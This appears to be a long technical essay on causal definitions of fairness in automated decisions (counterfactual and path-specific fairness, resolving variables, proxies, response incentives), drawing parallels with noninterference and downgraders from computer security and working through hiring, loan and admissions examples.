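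Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter definition, which would require D(a) and D(a') to be equal with probability 1. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) calls a similar requirement strong counterfactual fairness. A lender who ignored group and flipped a coin could fail the stricter definition if we imagine a fresh flip in the counterfactual world. Kusner and colleagues kept the weaker version because they found it more elegant and doubted that independent randomness was unfair. That doubt seems reasonable for the lender who ignores group, but the lender who swaps heads and tails also satisfies the weaker version. Guldogan and colleagues state the definition for given background values instead of given observed details. This stops changes in different people's decisions from cancelling out, but the definition still compares probabilities, so both lenders pass.

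### When the two tests disagree

To measure how far a program departs from noninterference, Teuber and Beckert define its fairness spread. For each combination of the other inputs, take the approval probability of the best-treated group and subtract that of the worst-treated group. Then average these differences, weighting each combination by how common it is:

S = sum over x of Pr(X = x) × (highest approval probability at x - lowest approval probability at x).

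Teuber and Beckert derive S from the security measure in the password example, the chance V that an attacker guesses the secret in one attempt. V is a poor measure of fairness. If 98% of people belong to one group, guessing that group is right 98% of the time, and the program's treatment of the other 2% may not affect V. They therefore calculate V as if all n groups were equally common, and then set S = n × V - 1.

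The spread of the joined program, with background values in place of x, measures fairness in the world. With two groups, the spread is the share of people whose decision would have been different had they belonged to the other group. With more groups, it is an upper limit on the share whose decision would have been different had they belonged to some other group.

The first example adapts an insurance case from Kusner and colleagues. In the model, gender and aggressiveness both affect the power of a driver's engine, but only aggressiveness affects accidents:

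- engine = 3 × gender + 8 × aggressiveness
- accidents = 20 × aggressiveness

The insurer wants to charge more when accidents would exceed 12 but cannot observe aggressiveness. One rule predicts accidents from engine power alone. It does not use gender, so it passes the interface test. But a driver with an aggressiveness of 0.5 has an engine power of 4 if gender is 0 and 7 if gender is 1, so the rule predicts more accidents for the same driver if gender is 1. Its fairness spread under the causal model is 0.36, so 36% of drivers would have received the opposite decision if their gender had been different.

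The other rule uses both engine power and gender. Subtracting 3 × gender from engine power leaves 8 × aggressiveness, so an insurer can recover the accident figure as 2.5 × (engine - 3 × gender). Changing the driver's gender in the model then leaves this figure unchanged. The spread is 0, so this is the counterfactually fair rule even though it uses gender.

Ordinary regression is enough to find such a rule in this case. Kusner and colleagues prove that in a linear model of this shape, regression on the affected variable alone gives an unfair predictor, and adding the protected variable makes it fair. However, the result depends on the protected variable having no effect on the outcome. In another of their examples, a university predicts students' success after graduation, and discrimination directly lowers the success of one gender. A regression that includes gender will then learn and reproduce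 the effect of the discrimination.

In the second example, the ranking of two programs reverses. Teuber and Beckert compare two programs that approve loans for ten age groups, numbered 0 to 9. The first requires a credit score of at least 8 from everyone. The second requires a score of at least 8 from groups 6 to 9, but only 6 from the younger groups.

| Program | Spread when tested alone | Spread under the causal model |
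|---|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 0 | 0.27 |
| Lower threshold for younger applicants | 0.2 | 0.23 |

When Teuber and Beckert test the programs alone, all scores from 1 to 10 are equally common. Only scores of 6 and 7 lead to different decisions by age, which gives 2/10. In their causal model, which is purely an illustration, the credit score is the sum of income and a neighbourhood value. The two age groups live in different neighbourhoods, and older applicants' neighbourhoods add two points more on average. The uniform threshold preserves this advantage. The second program requires two extra points from older applicants, so it is slightly fairer.

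The second program exactly offsets the advantage on average, and at every income level it approves the same proportion of older and younger applicants. It still has a spread of 0.23 because the model draws two separate neighbourhood values for each person, one for each age range, and someone who does well in one may do badly in the other. If the model instead drew a single value and added two points for older applicants, the spread would fall to 0 for the second program and about 0.19 for the first, although both versions of the model predict the same data on applicants.

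## Forbidding only some paths

Counterfactual fairness rules out even the influences that most people accept. The best-known example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. In the records of 4,526 applicants that Chiappa and Gillam use, the university admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) recounts how Peter Bickel and his co-authors explained this apparent discrimination in 1975. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department they had a slightly higher admission rate than men.

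For example, suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first and 20 to the second, 48 + 4 = 52 men get in. If 20 of 100 women apply to the first and 80 to the second, only 12 + 16 = 28 women get in.

These admissions would still violate counterfactual fairness. Sex affects the choice of department and the department affects the decision, so a rejected woman might have got in as a man because she would have applied to the easier department. Chiappa and Gillam think this criterion is too strict, because they do not regard the effect through department choice as unfair. In the version published in 2019, Silvia Chiappa, the sole author, adds that the effect is not unfair "as far as the college is concerned", whereas treating equally qualified men and women differently within a department would be unfair. The qualification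 about the college matters because schools or families may have steered women away from some subjects for bad reasons.

A ban on total influence can also be too lenient. Judea Pearl mentions a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots directly but also prevents pregnancies, which cause clots too. The two effects can cancel out, leaving no total effect. In the same way, the ban could allow a direct penalty for women if it exactly offset an advantage they had by another route.

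### Changing a variable along chosen paths

To find the direct effect of one variable on another, an analyst can hold everything in between fixed. That doesn't work for an indirect effect, because there is nothing to hold fixed that would shut off the direct arrow. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, solved this by changing the values that each equation receives. To compute a path-specific effect:

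1. Choose the arrows in the causal graph that make up the paths of interest.
2. Wherever a chosen arrow enters an equation, use the value that follows from changing A.
3. Wherever any other arrow enters, use the value the variable would have had at the baseline, where A keeps its original value.
4. Recompute the outcome and subtract the baseline outcome.

With one intermediate variable M, Y(a, M(b)) is the outcome when A = a along the direct arrow to Y, while M has the value it would have had if A were b. This is a nested counterfactual because M(b) is itself a counterfactual. The natural direct effect of changing A from b to a is Y(a, M(b)) - Y(b), and the indirect effect is Y(b, M(a)) - Y(b).

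*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) uses smoking as an example where the notation makes practical sense, though it can seem artificial because nobody can be in group a and group b at once. A nicotine patch gives someone a smoker's nicotine but a non-smoker's exposure to smoke, so it produces some effects of smoking without the others.

An American appeals court used a similar idea in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996) when it asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee's race been different and "everything else had been the same". Pearl interprets this as a question about the natural direct effect, with the employee's other attributes kept at their actual values.

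Forbidding natural direct effects is close to the interface test but slightly weaker than noninterference. Pearl also defines a "controlled" direct effect, where the analyst sets the intermediate variables to any chosen values. If we treat a program's other inputs as the intermediate variables, a controlled direct effect at even one setting is interference. In Pearl's illustration, a patient takes aspirin only if treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because without treatment they take no aspirin, but it has a controlled direct effect when the patient is given aspirin. Likewise, a program that penalised a group only at ratings no applicant has would violate noninterference without affecting anyone.

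Chiappa and Gillam call a decision path-specifically counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the protected variable been different along the unfair paths only. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, state the condition formally. In the notation used for counterfactual fairness, it is

Path-specific counterfactual fairness requires that, among people with X = x and A = a, changing A to a' along only the unfair paths leaves the distribution of the decision D unchanged: Pr(D(a' on unfair paths, a on the rest) = d | X = x, A = a) = Pr(D(a) = d | X = x, A = a).

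As Tang and colleagues note, this becomes counterfactual fairness when every path counts as unfair. When only the direct path counts as unfair, it compares the decisions an interface test would compare, at the inputs applicants actually have.

### The applicant's corrected score

In the hiring example, the only acceptable effect of A is the one that runs through the applicant's own choice of posts. So we set A to 0 in the formula and in the rating equation, but leave it at 1 in the experience equation. The nested counterfactual is

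Score(0, M(0), L(1, M(0))).

Both background values are 2, as before. Working from the inside out:

- Rating: M = 10 - 0 + 2 = 12.
- Experience: L = 5 - 2 + 0.5 × 12 + 2 = 11.
- Score: 12 + 2 × 11 - 0 = 34.

This is 11 points above the actual score of 23. Three of those points come from removing the deduction, 4 from the higher rating, and 4 from the 2 extra points of experience that the higher rating would have led to, since experience has a weight of 2. The applicant would have scored 38, another 4 points higher, if A had changed along every path. Those 4 points come from the applicant's choice of general posts. The contributions add up because the model is linear. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total effect in other models.

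Whether these differences matter depends on where the firm sets its cut-off for an interview:

| Cut-off | Actual score (23) | A changed at the input only (26) | A changed on unfair paths (34) | A changed on all paths (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 36 | No | No | No | Yes |

With a cut-off of 30, the applicant's rejection passes the interface test but violates both path-specific and ordinary counterfactual fairness. With a cut-off of 36, it violates only ordinary counterfactual fairness, but the same cut-off would also violate path-specific fairness for some other applicants. For example, a member of group 1 whose background values were both 3 would score 27, and would score 38 after the correction.

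The firm could satisfy the path-specific definition by using the formula M + 2L + 8A, which gives the applicant 34. This formula fails the interface test, because changing only its input A lowers the score to 26. It also fails counterfactual fairness, because the applicant would have scored 38 in group 0. M + 2L, M + 2L + 8A and M + 2L + 12A each satisfy exactly one of the three definitions. The firm can't avoid choosing among the definitions by changing the weights on the rating and the experience, unless it discards information.

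### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues thought that judging every path separately would be tedious, so they labelled variables instead. They described a sceptic, who objects to every path from the protected variable to the decision unless something justifies it, and a benevolent observer, who accepts every path unless there is a particular reason to object.

On the sceptical view, the analyst marks a variable that A affects as resolving if people accept A's influence on it as non-discriminatory. A variable V then exhibits unresolved discrimination if V is not resolving and some causal path from A to V does not pass through a resolving variable. If department choice is resolving, the Berkeley decisions show no unresolved discrimination as long as sex has no direct effect on them. If nothing is resolving, the definition forbids every causal path from A to V. Resolving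 variables are much like the trusted components that some security policies allow to release secret information.

On the benevolent view, the analyst marks some of the affected variables as proxies. V exhibits potential proxy discrimination if V is not itself a proxy and some causal path from A to V passes through a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues say "potential" because a proxy's effects along different paths may cancel out. To test for actual proxy discrimination, they intervene on the proxy P, and require that

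Pr(D = d | do(P = p)) = Pr(D = d | do(P = p')) for all values p and p'.

Focusing on proxies is appealing partly because researchers can often change one, such as the name on an application, when they cannot change a person's race.

Suppose the hiring firm treats the earlier rating as a proxy. If we fix M at m, the formula M + 2L becomes 10 + 2m - 4A + 2e_L. Each extra point of rating raises the score by 2, so the formula fails. To pass, the firm has to offset the rating's effect on experience. It can use the formula 2L - M, which equals 10 - 4A + 2e_L whatever the rating is. The negative weight on M only cancels the help that a good rating gave the applicant in gaining experience. The applicant now scores 18 - 8 = 10, on a different scale from the earlier scores.

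This calculation needs the causal effect of ratings on experience, which is 0.5 in the example. Kilbertus and colleagues warn against estimating it by regressing experience on ratings alone. Members of group 1 have both lower ratings and less experience for a separate reason, their choice of posts, so the regression would overstate the effect.

Labelling variables is simpler than labelling paths, but it can't express the verdicts in the hiring example. If the firm marks experience as resolving, it also permits the employer's bias that reaches the score through experience. If it doesn't, the sceptic forbids the effect of the applicant's choices. Marking the rating as a proxy handles both correctly, but doesn't rule out the 3-point deduction, whose path doesn't pass through any proxy, so the firm would have to ban that separately. Kilbertus and colleagues say their two labels cover most relevant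 scenarios, which may be true, but they don't cover this fairly ordinary case.

They also found that the sceptical approach often requires the formula to read the protected variable A. Suppose a feature depends on both A and a resolving variable. A formula that can't read A can't subtract A's unaccepted influence from the feature, so in general it must drop the feature and lose the accepted influence too.

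Other writers use "proxy" differently. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares definitions based on correlation, causation and intention. Some authors call a postcode a proxy for race because the two are correlated, whether or not race affects where people live or the decision uses the postcode. Tschantz warns that there are so many ways to measure such associations that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label almost any feature a proxy. The causal definition avoids this problem, but it requires the analyst to know which variables A affects.

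### Constraining the forbidden effect during training

Nabi and Shpitser treat the available data as coming from an unfair world, and look for the most similar probability distribution in which the effect along the forbidden paths is absent or small. In practice, they fit a statistical model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the data most probable while keeping the estimated path-specific effect within chosen limits. This assumes that the effect can be determined from the data, which is not always true.

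New applicants still come from the unfair world, so their ratings already reflect the earlier employer's bias, and constraining the model's parameters doesn't change those ratings. Nabi and Shpitser therefore ignore the individual's values for variables of this kind and average over the values that the constrained model predicts for someone with the same unaffected characteristics, such as age.

They tried this on two datasets:

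- **Reoffending.** Records from Broward County in Florida include defendants' race, prior convictions and whether they reoffended within two years. Nabi and Shpitser assumed, for illustration, that prior convictions were a fair basis for prediction and forbade only the direct effect of race. Without a constraint, changing race from white to Black multiplied the odds of predicted reoffending by 1.3. They restricted this figure to between 0.95 and 1.05, where 1 means no effect. Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%, while dropping race from the model gave 64.0%.
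- **Income.** In the Adult dataset, with records on 48,842 people, the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Nabi and Shpitser forbade the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. Without a constraint, a woman's odds of a high predicted income would have been 3.16 times higher if her sex and marital status had been as they would be for a man. With the same limits of 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. Dropping sex from the model left accuracy at 82%, but in their view did not remove the discrimination.

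In the reoffending example, the result depends heavily on the assumption about prior convictions. If police stop Black residents more often, prior convictions resemble the earlier employer's rating, and the method would carry over that unfairness even though its predictions met the fairness criterion.

In the hiring example, averaging leaves the firm unable to distinguish between applicants in the same group. Suppose the firm removes the deduction and the bias in ratings, then averages over ratings and experience. Every member of group 1 gets an average rating of 10, average experience of 8 and a score of 26. Every member of group 0 gets a score of 30. Real data would include some unaffected variables, so the predictions would vary a little more. Nabi and Shpitser accept that their method ignores known information about people. They consider this unavoidable because they regard using all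 the information as effectively as possible as discriminatory.

### Correcting each person's details

Chiappa and Gillam argue that this loss is avoidable. They remove only the unfair part of each affected variable, which gives the applicant a rating of 12, experience of 11 and a score of 34. This score is 8 points above the group average of 26 because of the applicant's background values, which averaging discards. Chiappa and Gillam make the same objection to the proxy method. The formula 2L - M keeps what is distinctive about an applicant's experience but cancels the whole rating, including the 2 points by which this applicant did better than the model predicts.

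In the hiring example, subtraction gives each person's background values exactly, but with real data the fitted equations may be wrong. If the rating depends on group in a way the model omits, that dependence ends up in the estimated background values, and the correction doesn't remove it. Chiappa and Gillam therefore infer hidden variables with a neural network and penalise it during training if those variables differ between the groups. A stronger penalty removes more unfairness but also more information about each person.

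They first tested the method on Berkeley records that they had altered so that sex directly lowered women's chances of admission. Predictions from department and sex were right 71.6% of the time. Predictions from department alone, the target for a fair method, were right 67.9% of the time, and their method was right 67.1% of the time.

For the income data, Chiappa used the same causal graph as Nabi and Shpitser. Ordinary predictions were right for 82.7% of people. The corrected predictions were right for 81.2% with no penalty and 73.4% with the strongest penalty. When accuracy was about 78%, the hidden variables looked similar for men and women, and Chiappa treats this as the accuracy of a fair model. Nabi and Shpitser's method was right for 73.8% with a limit too loose to rule anything out, and 73.4% with the strict limit of 1.05. Nearly all of that method's loss of accuracy therefore came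 from averaging. The 78% figure is less certain because it rests on a visual comparison of two distributions.

In a third dataset, of 1,000 German loan applicants, accuracy was 76.0% with or without the correction. All these figures measure agreement with past outcomes, which the forbidden paths may have influenced, so they do not show whether the corrected predictions are fair.

### Race and oxygen readings

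Path-specific effects can also help locate a disparity in human decisions. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to read too high for patients with dark skin. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked how much this error affects the use of invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube.

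The study compared the expected outcome for Black patients with their expected outcome in a nested counterfactual, where their oxygen measurements are what they would have been had the patients been white, but race keeps its actual value everywhere else, including in its effect on other test results. The data came from 37,222 intensive-care admissions at hospitals across the United States and 4,897 at one hospital in Boston.

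The path through oxygen measurements made ventilation slightly less common for Black patients, by 0.21 percentage points in the national data and 0.46 in Boston. It also made ventilation last longer, by 2.3 hours in the national data and 7.4 in Boston. When Zhang and colleagues ignored the other test results, as some earlier studies had done, the estimated disparity could grow or reverse.

The oxygen measurements in this analysis include both the oximeter's reading and the true level from a blood test, so the estimates may reflect real differences in patients' oxygen levels as well as the device's errors. The estimates also depend on the assumed graph, and a hidden common cause of the oxygen measurements and the other test results would invalidate them.

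### Who decides which paths are fair

None of these methods determines which paths are unfair. Tang and colleagues describe resolving variables and proxies as variables that A affects and that have "user-specified characteristics". Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue" and use human intuition as their standard. A fitness test may be a reasonable basis for hiring construction workers but not accountants, so the path from sex through the test to the hiring decision would be fair for the construction job and unfair for the accounting job. For the construction job, they would still forbid any influence of sex through the number of children an applicant has, because bearing children should not harm women's careers.

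These examples rest on relevance to the job, but responsibility is another possible ground. Tang and colleagues describe a family of theories of justice that start from equality and allow departures from it when they result from people's responsible choices. Such theories would support accepting department choice at Berkeley, if the choice was really the applicants' own.

Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2022) call for input from policymakers, legal experts or the general public on which paths to forbid. Tschantz likewise leaves it to domain experts, democratic processes or public opinion to decide which attributes decision-makers may not use proxies for. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) adds that the choice of paths depends on ethical standards and on what the variables mean in context.

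An employer that decided which paths count as fair could clear itself by calling an inconvenient path fair. In the hiring example, the disputed path is the applicant's choice of general posts. People may judge that path unfair if members of group 1 avoid specialist posts because they expect hostility there. Treating it as unfair raises the corrected score from 34 to 38. The cut-off is 36, so that judgment alone decides whether the rejection was fair.

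## Approved intermediaries in security policies and in causal graphs

Even a military computer system has to release some secret information. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues, 2013) mentions battle plans that commanders must distribute, freedom-of-information requests and encrypted messages that cross public networks. The usual solution is a trusted component, often called a downgrader, that all secret information must pass through on its way to the public. Resolving variables have a similar role in fairness.

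### Secrets that pass through a trusted component

The main example in Rushby's report is a device that encrypts messages before they go onto a network. Messages arrive in plain text on the "Red" side and leave from the "Black" side. Their bodies pass through an encryption unit, while their headers take a separate bypass because the network has to read them. The policy allows information to get from Red to Black only through these two components. Security researchers call such policies intransitive, because Red may influence the encryption unit and the encryption unit may influence Black, but Red may not influence Black directly.

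The 1982 definition can't express this. Suppose user H handles secrets, D is the downgrader and L is the public. If we forbid H to interfere with L, then deleting all of H's commands must make no difference to what L sees, so L can never learn anything about H, even what D decides to release. If we lift the ban, H can send secrets straight to L. The only sensible reading of the old definition that Rushby found here splits D into two halves that never communicate. One half receives from H and the other sends to L, so nothing gets released.

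Haigh and Young (1987), in *Extending the Noninterference Version of MLS for SAT*, solved the problem by deleting fewer commands. As Rushby restates their idea, a command from H should stay if D acts afterwards, since D may have passed on the news. To find out which commands stay, begin with a list containing only the observer and work backwards from the last command:

1. If the user who issued the command may directly influence somebody on the list, keep the command and add that user to the list.
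2. Otherwise, delete the command.

The system is secure if every observer sees the same thing after the full sequence as after the shortened one. Here is what the two rules leave for L when H issues the command h and D issues the command d:

| Commands, in order | 1982 rule | Haigh and Young's rule |
|---|---|---|
| h | nothing | nothing |
| h, d | d | h, d |
| d, h | d | d |
| h, d, h | d | h, d |

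In the last row, L may learn about the first h but not the second, because D does not act after the second. If D never acts, L learns nothing about H.

Rushby proved that the two rules agree when the policy is transitive, as in ordinary military classification, and gave a way to verify a system one command at a time. The main condition is that any change a command makes to what a user sees depends only on what that user and the command's issuer could already see.

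### What two downgraders can give away

Haigh and Young's definition lets the public learn slightly more than it should. *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (van der Meyden, 2008) repeats a counterexample first published in 2007. In it, the secret user H1 may influence only the downgrader D1, the secret user H2 may influence only the downgrader D2, and both downgraders may influence the public user L.

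Suppose H1 acts, then H2, then D1, then D2. In a second run, H2 acts before H1 and the rest is the same. Haigh and Young's rule keeps all four commands in order in both runs, so it accepts a system that shows L the complete list, including which secret user acted first. But D1 and D2 each see the same things in both runs. L therefore learns an order that D1 and D2, its only approved sources, couldn't work out even by pooling everything they know.

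Van der Meyden's repair works out the most that each user could legitimately know. A user who acts can pass on, at most, what they were entitled to know at that moment. L can then learn that H1 acted and that H2 acted, but not in which order, so a secure system must show L the same thing in both runs. Van der Meyden (2015) proved that Rushby's command-by-command conditions guarantee this stricter property. The flaw was therefore in the original definition, and systems verified by Rushby's method already meet the stricter one.

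In *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference*, van der Meyden (2012) points out that the stricter property still allows a downgrader to forward an email attachment without opening it. An even stricter version lets users pass on only what they have observed. But Eggert and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary finite system satisfies that version, while the earlier definitions have efficient tests.

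### The same cut in a causal graph

A decision shows no unresolved discrimination when every causal path from the protected variable A to the decision passes through a resolving variable. The resolving variables separate A from the decision just as the encryption unit and the bypass separate Red from Black. This parallel comes from comparing the two definitions, but part of it is easy to prove. If we intervene to fix every resolving variable, we remove the arrows into those variables. No causal path from A to the decision remains, so changing A cannot change the decision. This is noninterference, with A as the secret input and the resolving and background variables as public inputs.

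Van der Meyden's counterexample doesn't carry over to causal graphs. In the counterexample, the machine records the order of events, and L can see this record, which doesn't pass through either downgrader. In a causal graph, the record would be a variable on a path that avoids the approved variables, and the fairness definition would forbid influence along that path if the analyst had included the record.

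Teuber and Beckert also hold an approved variable fixed to check path-specific fairness with security tools. They give the joined program an extra public input for the approved variable, so that it keeps its value when the group changes. In their loan example, neighbourhood might be a legitimate consideration because the applicant's property secures the loan. Without neighbourhood approved, the program with a uniform credit threshold has a fairness spread of 0.27, and the program with a lower threshold for younger applicants has a spread of 0.23. With neighbourhood approved, the spreads fall to 0 and 0.19, so the uniform threshold becomes the fairer of the two.

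Fixing a whole variable is cruder than choosing paths. In the hiring example, suppose we approve specialist experience, hold it at the applicant's actual 9 and change A everywhere else. The rating rises to 12 and the score to 12 + 18 = 30, which is 4 points below the 34 from the path-specific calculation. The applicant loses those 4 points because the earlier employer's bias reduced their experience, and approving experience means approving that loss too. If the firm scored applicants on experience alone, as 2L, every path from A would pass through the approved variable. The formula would show no unresolved discrimination, but this applicant would score 18 instead of the 22 they would have scored without the earlier employer's bias.

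We could get the finer result by splitting the variable, much as security engineers divide a component of a design into smaller parts. Van der Meyden proves that a system that respects the detailed design also respects the original one, as long as the detailed design adds no flow that the original prohibited. The applicant's 9 for experience consists of 4 from the rating (half of 8) and 5 from everything else, including the choice of posts. If we approve only the second part and hold it at 5, the rating's part becomes 6, so experience is 11 and the score is 34 again. But a real employer's records would contain only the total, and we would need the equation for experience to separate it into parts.

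### Who inspects the intermediary

Rushby's policy restricts the routes that information takes but not what passes along them, so an encryption unit that sent every message out in plain text would satisfy it. Rushby notes that specifying what the trusted components must do is a separate problem. *A Cut Principle for Information Flow* (2014) describes intransitive noninterference as checking only whether the "plumbing" is correct.

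Security engineers can work on the separate problem because they build the components. In Eggert and colleagues' account of the encryption device, the Red side may contain hostile code, but the encryption unit and the bypass are simple enough to verify. The bypass has rules about what a header may contain, and the encryption unit must encrypt everything it sends out. Engineers have also verified separation kernels, which are small operating-system cores that keep programs on a shared machine apart except where the policy lets them communicate. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) cites several large projects that proved intransitive policies for these kernels. *Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security* (Mantel and Reinhard, 2007) proposes conditions to control both what secrets a program releases and where it releases them.

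Researchers have disagreed about whether to blame the definition when a downgrader releases too much. Bill Roscoe and Michael Goldsmith criticised Haigh and Young's approach with examples of downgraders that leak. Von Oheimb (2004) replied that these downgraders were wrongly implemented, which explained at least part of the problem. This is a good defence in security, where somebody can find and correct the error.

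This approach works less well for fairness. Nobody built the Berkeley applicants' choice of department, and an admissions office can't test whether it reflects only the applicants' own interests or also pressure from their schools. The same choice may have different causes for different people. One woman may have applied to a competitive department because she loved the subject, and another because a teacher told her that engineering was for men. A resolving variable is a fact about a person that somebody has labelled acceptable. If the label turns out to be wrong, the university can only withdraw it or try to separate the acceptable influences from the unacceptable ones.

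### Equal treatment within approved categories

The lemma that Teuber and Beckert withdrew concerned another kind of approved exception. An auditor approves a set of categories, and each applicant's category may depend on both their group and their other details. The program must then satisfy a restricted form of noninterference:

if R(g1, u) = R(g2, u), then P(g1, u) = P(g2, u),

where g1 and g2 are groups, u stands for the other details, R gives the category and P gives the decision. In words, if changing an applicant's group leaves their category the same, it must also leave the decision the same. The lemma said that if group and other details are statistically independent, such a program has equal approval rates for all groups within each category.

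Marco Favier's counterexample needs only two groups, X and Y, and one yes-or-no detail, such as whether the applicant owns a car. All four combinations are equally common. The program accepts car owners in X and people without cars in Y.

| Group | Owns a car | Category | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | X | Accept |
| 0 | No | Y | Accept |
| 1 | Yes | Y | Reject |
| 1 | No | X | Reject |

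Changing an applicant's group always changes their category, so the restricted condition never applies and the program trivially satisfies it. Yet within each category, the program accepts everyone in group 0 and rejects everyone in group 1.

The proof went wrong because group and details can be dependent within a category even when they are independent in the whole population. A group's approval rate is the average of the decisions P(g, u) over the possible details u, weighted by how common each u is in that group. Without categories, if group and details are independent, the weights are the same for every group. Full noninterference makes the decisions the same too, so the approval rates must be equal. Within category X, however, everyone in group 0 owns a car and nobody in group 1 does, so the weights are completely different. Selecting people by something that depends on two independent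 variables generally makes those variables dependent among the people selected.

The counterexample is artificial, but the lemma also fails for the loan program that Teuber and Beckert used to illustrate it, which has thresholds of 8 for older applicants and 6 for younger ones. The approved exception puts older applicants with scores of 6 or 7 in one category and everyone else in another. Suppose scores from 1 to 10 are equally common. In the second category, younger applicants can have any of the ten scores, and the program approves five of those scores, or 50%. Older applicants can have only eight, and the program approves three, or 37.5%.

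The lemma does hold if the categories depend only on the other details and not on group. But then changing the group never changes the category, so the restricted condition is ordinary noninterference and the approved categories don't permit anything extra. Teuber and Beckert now say their restricted condition is not a suitable way to guarantee equal rates within categories, and they have also withdrawn a variant that permits exceptions under a stated condition.

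Favier's example also shows how much discrimination a resolving variable can permit. Suppose the category is a variable in a causal graph, affected by group and car ownership, and someone labels it resolving. The program uses only the category and car ownership to make its decisions. Every causal path from group to decision passes through the category, so there is no unresolved discrimination, yet the program accepts group 0 and nobody else. An applicant's group cannot be determined from either input alone, but the two together determine it exactly.

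People can approve variables that together reveal sex without intending to. Suppose an employer always puts women one grade below men with the same years of service, and people accept both grade and years of service as a basis for pay. The two variables together determine each employee's sex, so a pay formula that uses both can depend on sex.

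## Asking what an optimal decision-maker would respond to

All the methods so far need a decision rule to examine or adjust. A university that plans to train a model to predict applicants' grades doesn't have a rule yet, but it has already chosen what the model will see and what counts as a good prediction. Given those choices, any capable model may score better by depending on race. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and three co-authors show how to check for this with a causal graph before anyone trains a model.

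The approach assumes that the trained system will be good at its task, so the analyst doesn't need to know how it works inside. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, an earlier version of the work, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) see its main advantage as letting analysts judge a whole way of training models instead of one trained model at a time.

### Adding decisions and goals to a causal graph

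A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with two additional kinds of node. A decision node represents a choice, and a utility node represents how well things turned out. An arrow into a decision node shows what the decision-maker sees before choosing. Every other arrow still shows direct causation.

A structural causal influence model adds independent background variables and an equation for every variable except the decision. The decision's equation is the policy, a rule that turns what the decision-maker sees, and possibly a random draw, into a decision. Once we choose a policy, we have an ordinary structural causal model and can compute interventions and counterfactuals in it. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. For the university, the decision is the predicted grade, and the utility is higher when the prediction is closer to the actual grade.

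Write D(b) for the decision when the background variables have the values b, and D(x, b) for the decision with the same background values under do(X = x). A variable X has a response incentive if, for every optimal policy,

D(x, b) ≠ D(b) for some value x and some b.

A variable X has a response incentive when every optimal policy, once added to the causal model, violates noninterference with X as the secret input. A single optimal policy that never responds to X is therefore enough to rule one out.

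### Predicting grades

In the university's graph, race affects which high school an applicant attended. The high school affects the applicant's education, which affects their grade at university. Gender affects none of these. The model sees the applicant's high school and gender but not their race.

The graphical test for a response incentive has two steps:

1. For each thing the decision-maker sees, ask whether it could reveal anything more about the utility to someone who already knows the decision and all the other observations. If not, delete its arrow into the decision.
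2. In the graph that remains, look for a directed path from the variable to the decision. If there is no such path, no set of equations that fits the graph can produce a response incentive. If there is one, some set of equations does.

Step 1 requires only the graph. We check every route between the observation and the utility, following arrows in either direction. A route is blocked if it passes through a known variable, unless both of the route's arrows at that variable point into it. A route is also blocked if both arrows point into a variable and we know neither that variable nor anything it affects. If every route is blocked, the observation is useless.

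Gender's only route to accuracy runs through the predicted grade. That route is blocked because the predicted grade is the decision and therefore known, so we delete the arrow from gender to the prediction. High school has an open route through education and the actual grade, so we keep its arrow. Race then has a directed path to the prediction through high school, and gender has none. The graph therefore allows a response incentive on race and rules one out on gender. Unawareness would have suggested the opposite, because the model sees gender but not race.

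The university can remove the incentive by not showing the model the applicant's high school. The only remaining observation is gender, which is useless for predicting grades, so race no longer has a path to the prediction.

### The value of knowing someone's race

Decision analysts have long used a different concept, value of information, which is how much the best achievable expected utility increases when the decision-maker can see a variable before choosing. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the example of a game that pays 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin landed. A player who can't see the coin expects 0.5, and a player who can see it expects 1, so the value of information is 0.5. To test for it in a graph, we add an arrow from the variable to the decision and apply step 1.

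An invented example shows how it differs from a response incentive. Suppose two racial groups of equal size attend two high schools. Three quarters of group 0 and one quarter of group 1 attend the school whose students later average 70. The rest attend the other, whose students average 60. The model minimises the mean squared error of its predictions.

| | Model sees high school | Model doesn't see high school |
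|---|---|---|
| Best prediction | 70 or 60, depending on school | 65 for everyone |
| Response incentive on race | Yes | No |
| Reduction in squared error from also seeing race | 0 | 6.25 |

When the high school is an input to the model, race adds no information about the grade, so it has no value of information. But some applicants would have gone to the other school had their race been different, and their prediction would have changed by 10 points. When the school is not an input, none of the model's inputs depend on race, but adding race would improve its predictions, because it could predict 67.5 for group 0 and 62.5 for group 1.

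Each concept therefore gives opposite answers for race in the two designs. According to Carey and colleagues, Everitt and other co-authors argued in 2019 that a classifier with no incentive to infer a protected variable has no incentive to treat people differently because of it. Carey and colleagues suggest counting a design as having an unfair incentive only if the same variable has both a response incentive and a positive value of information.

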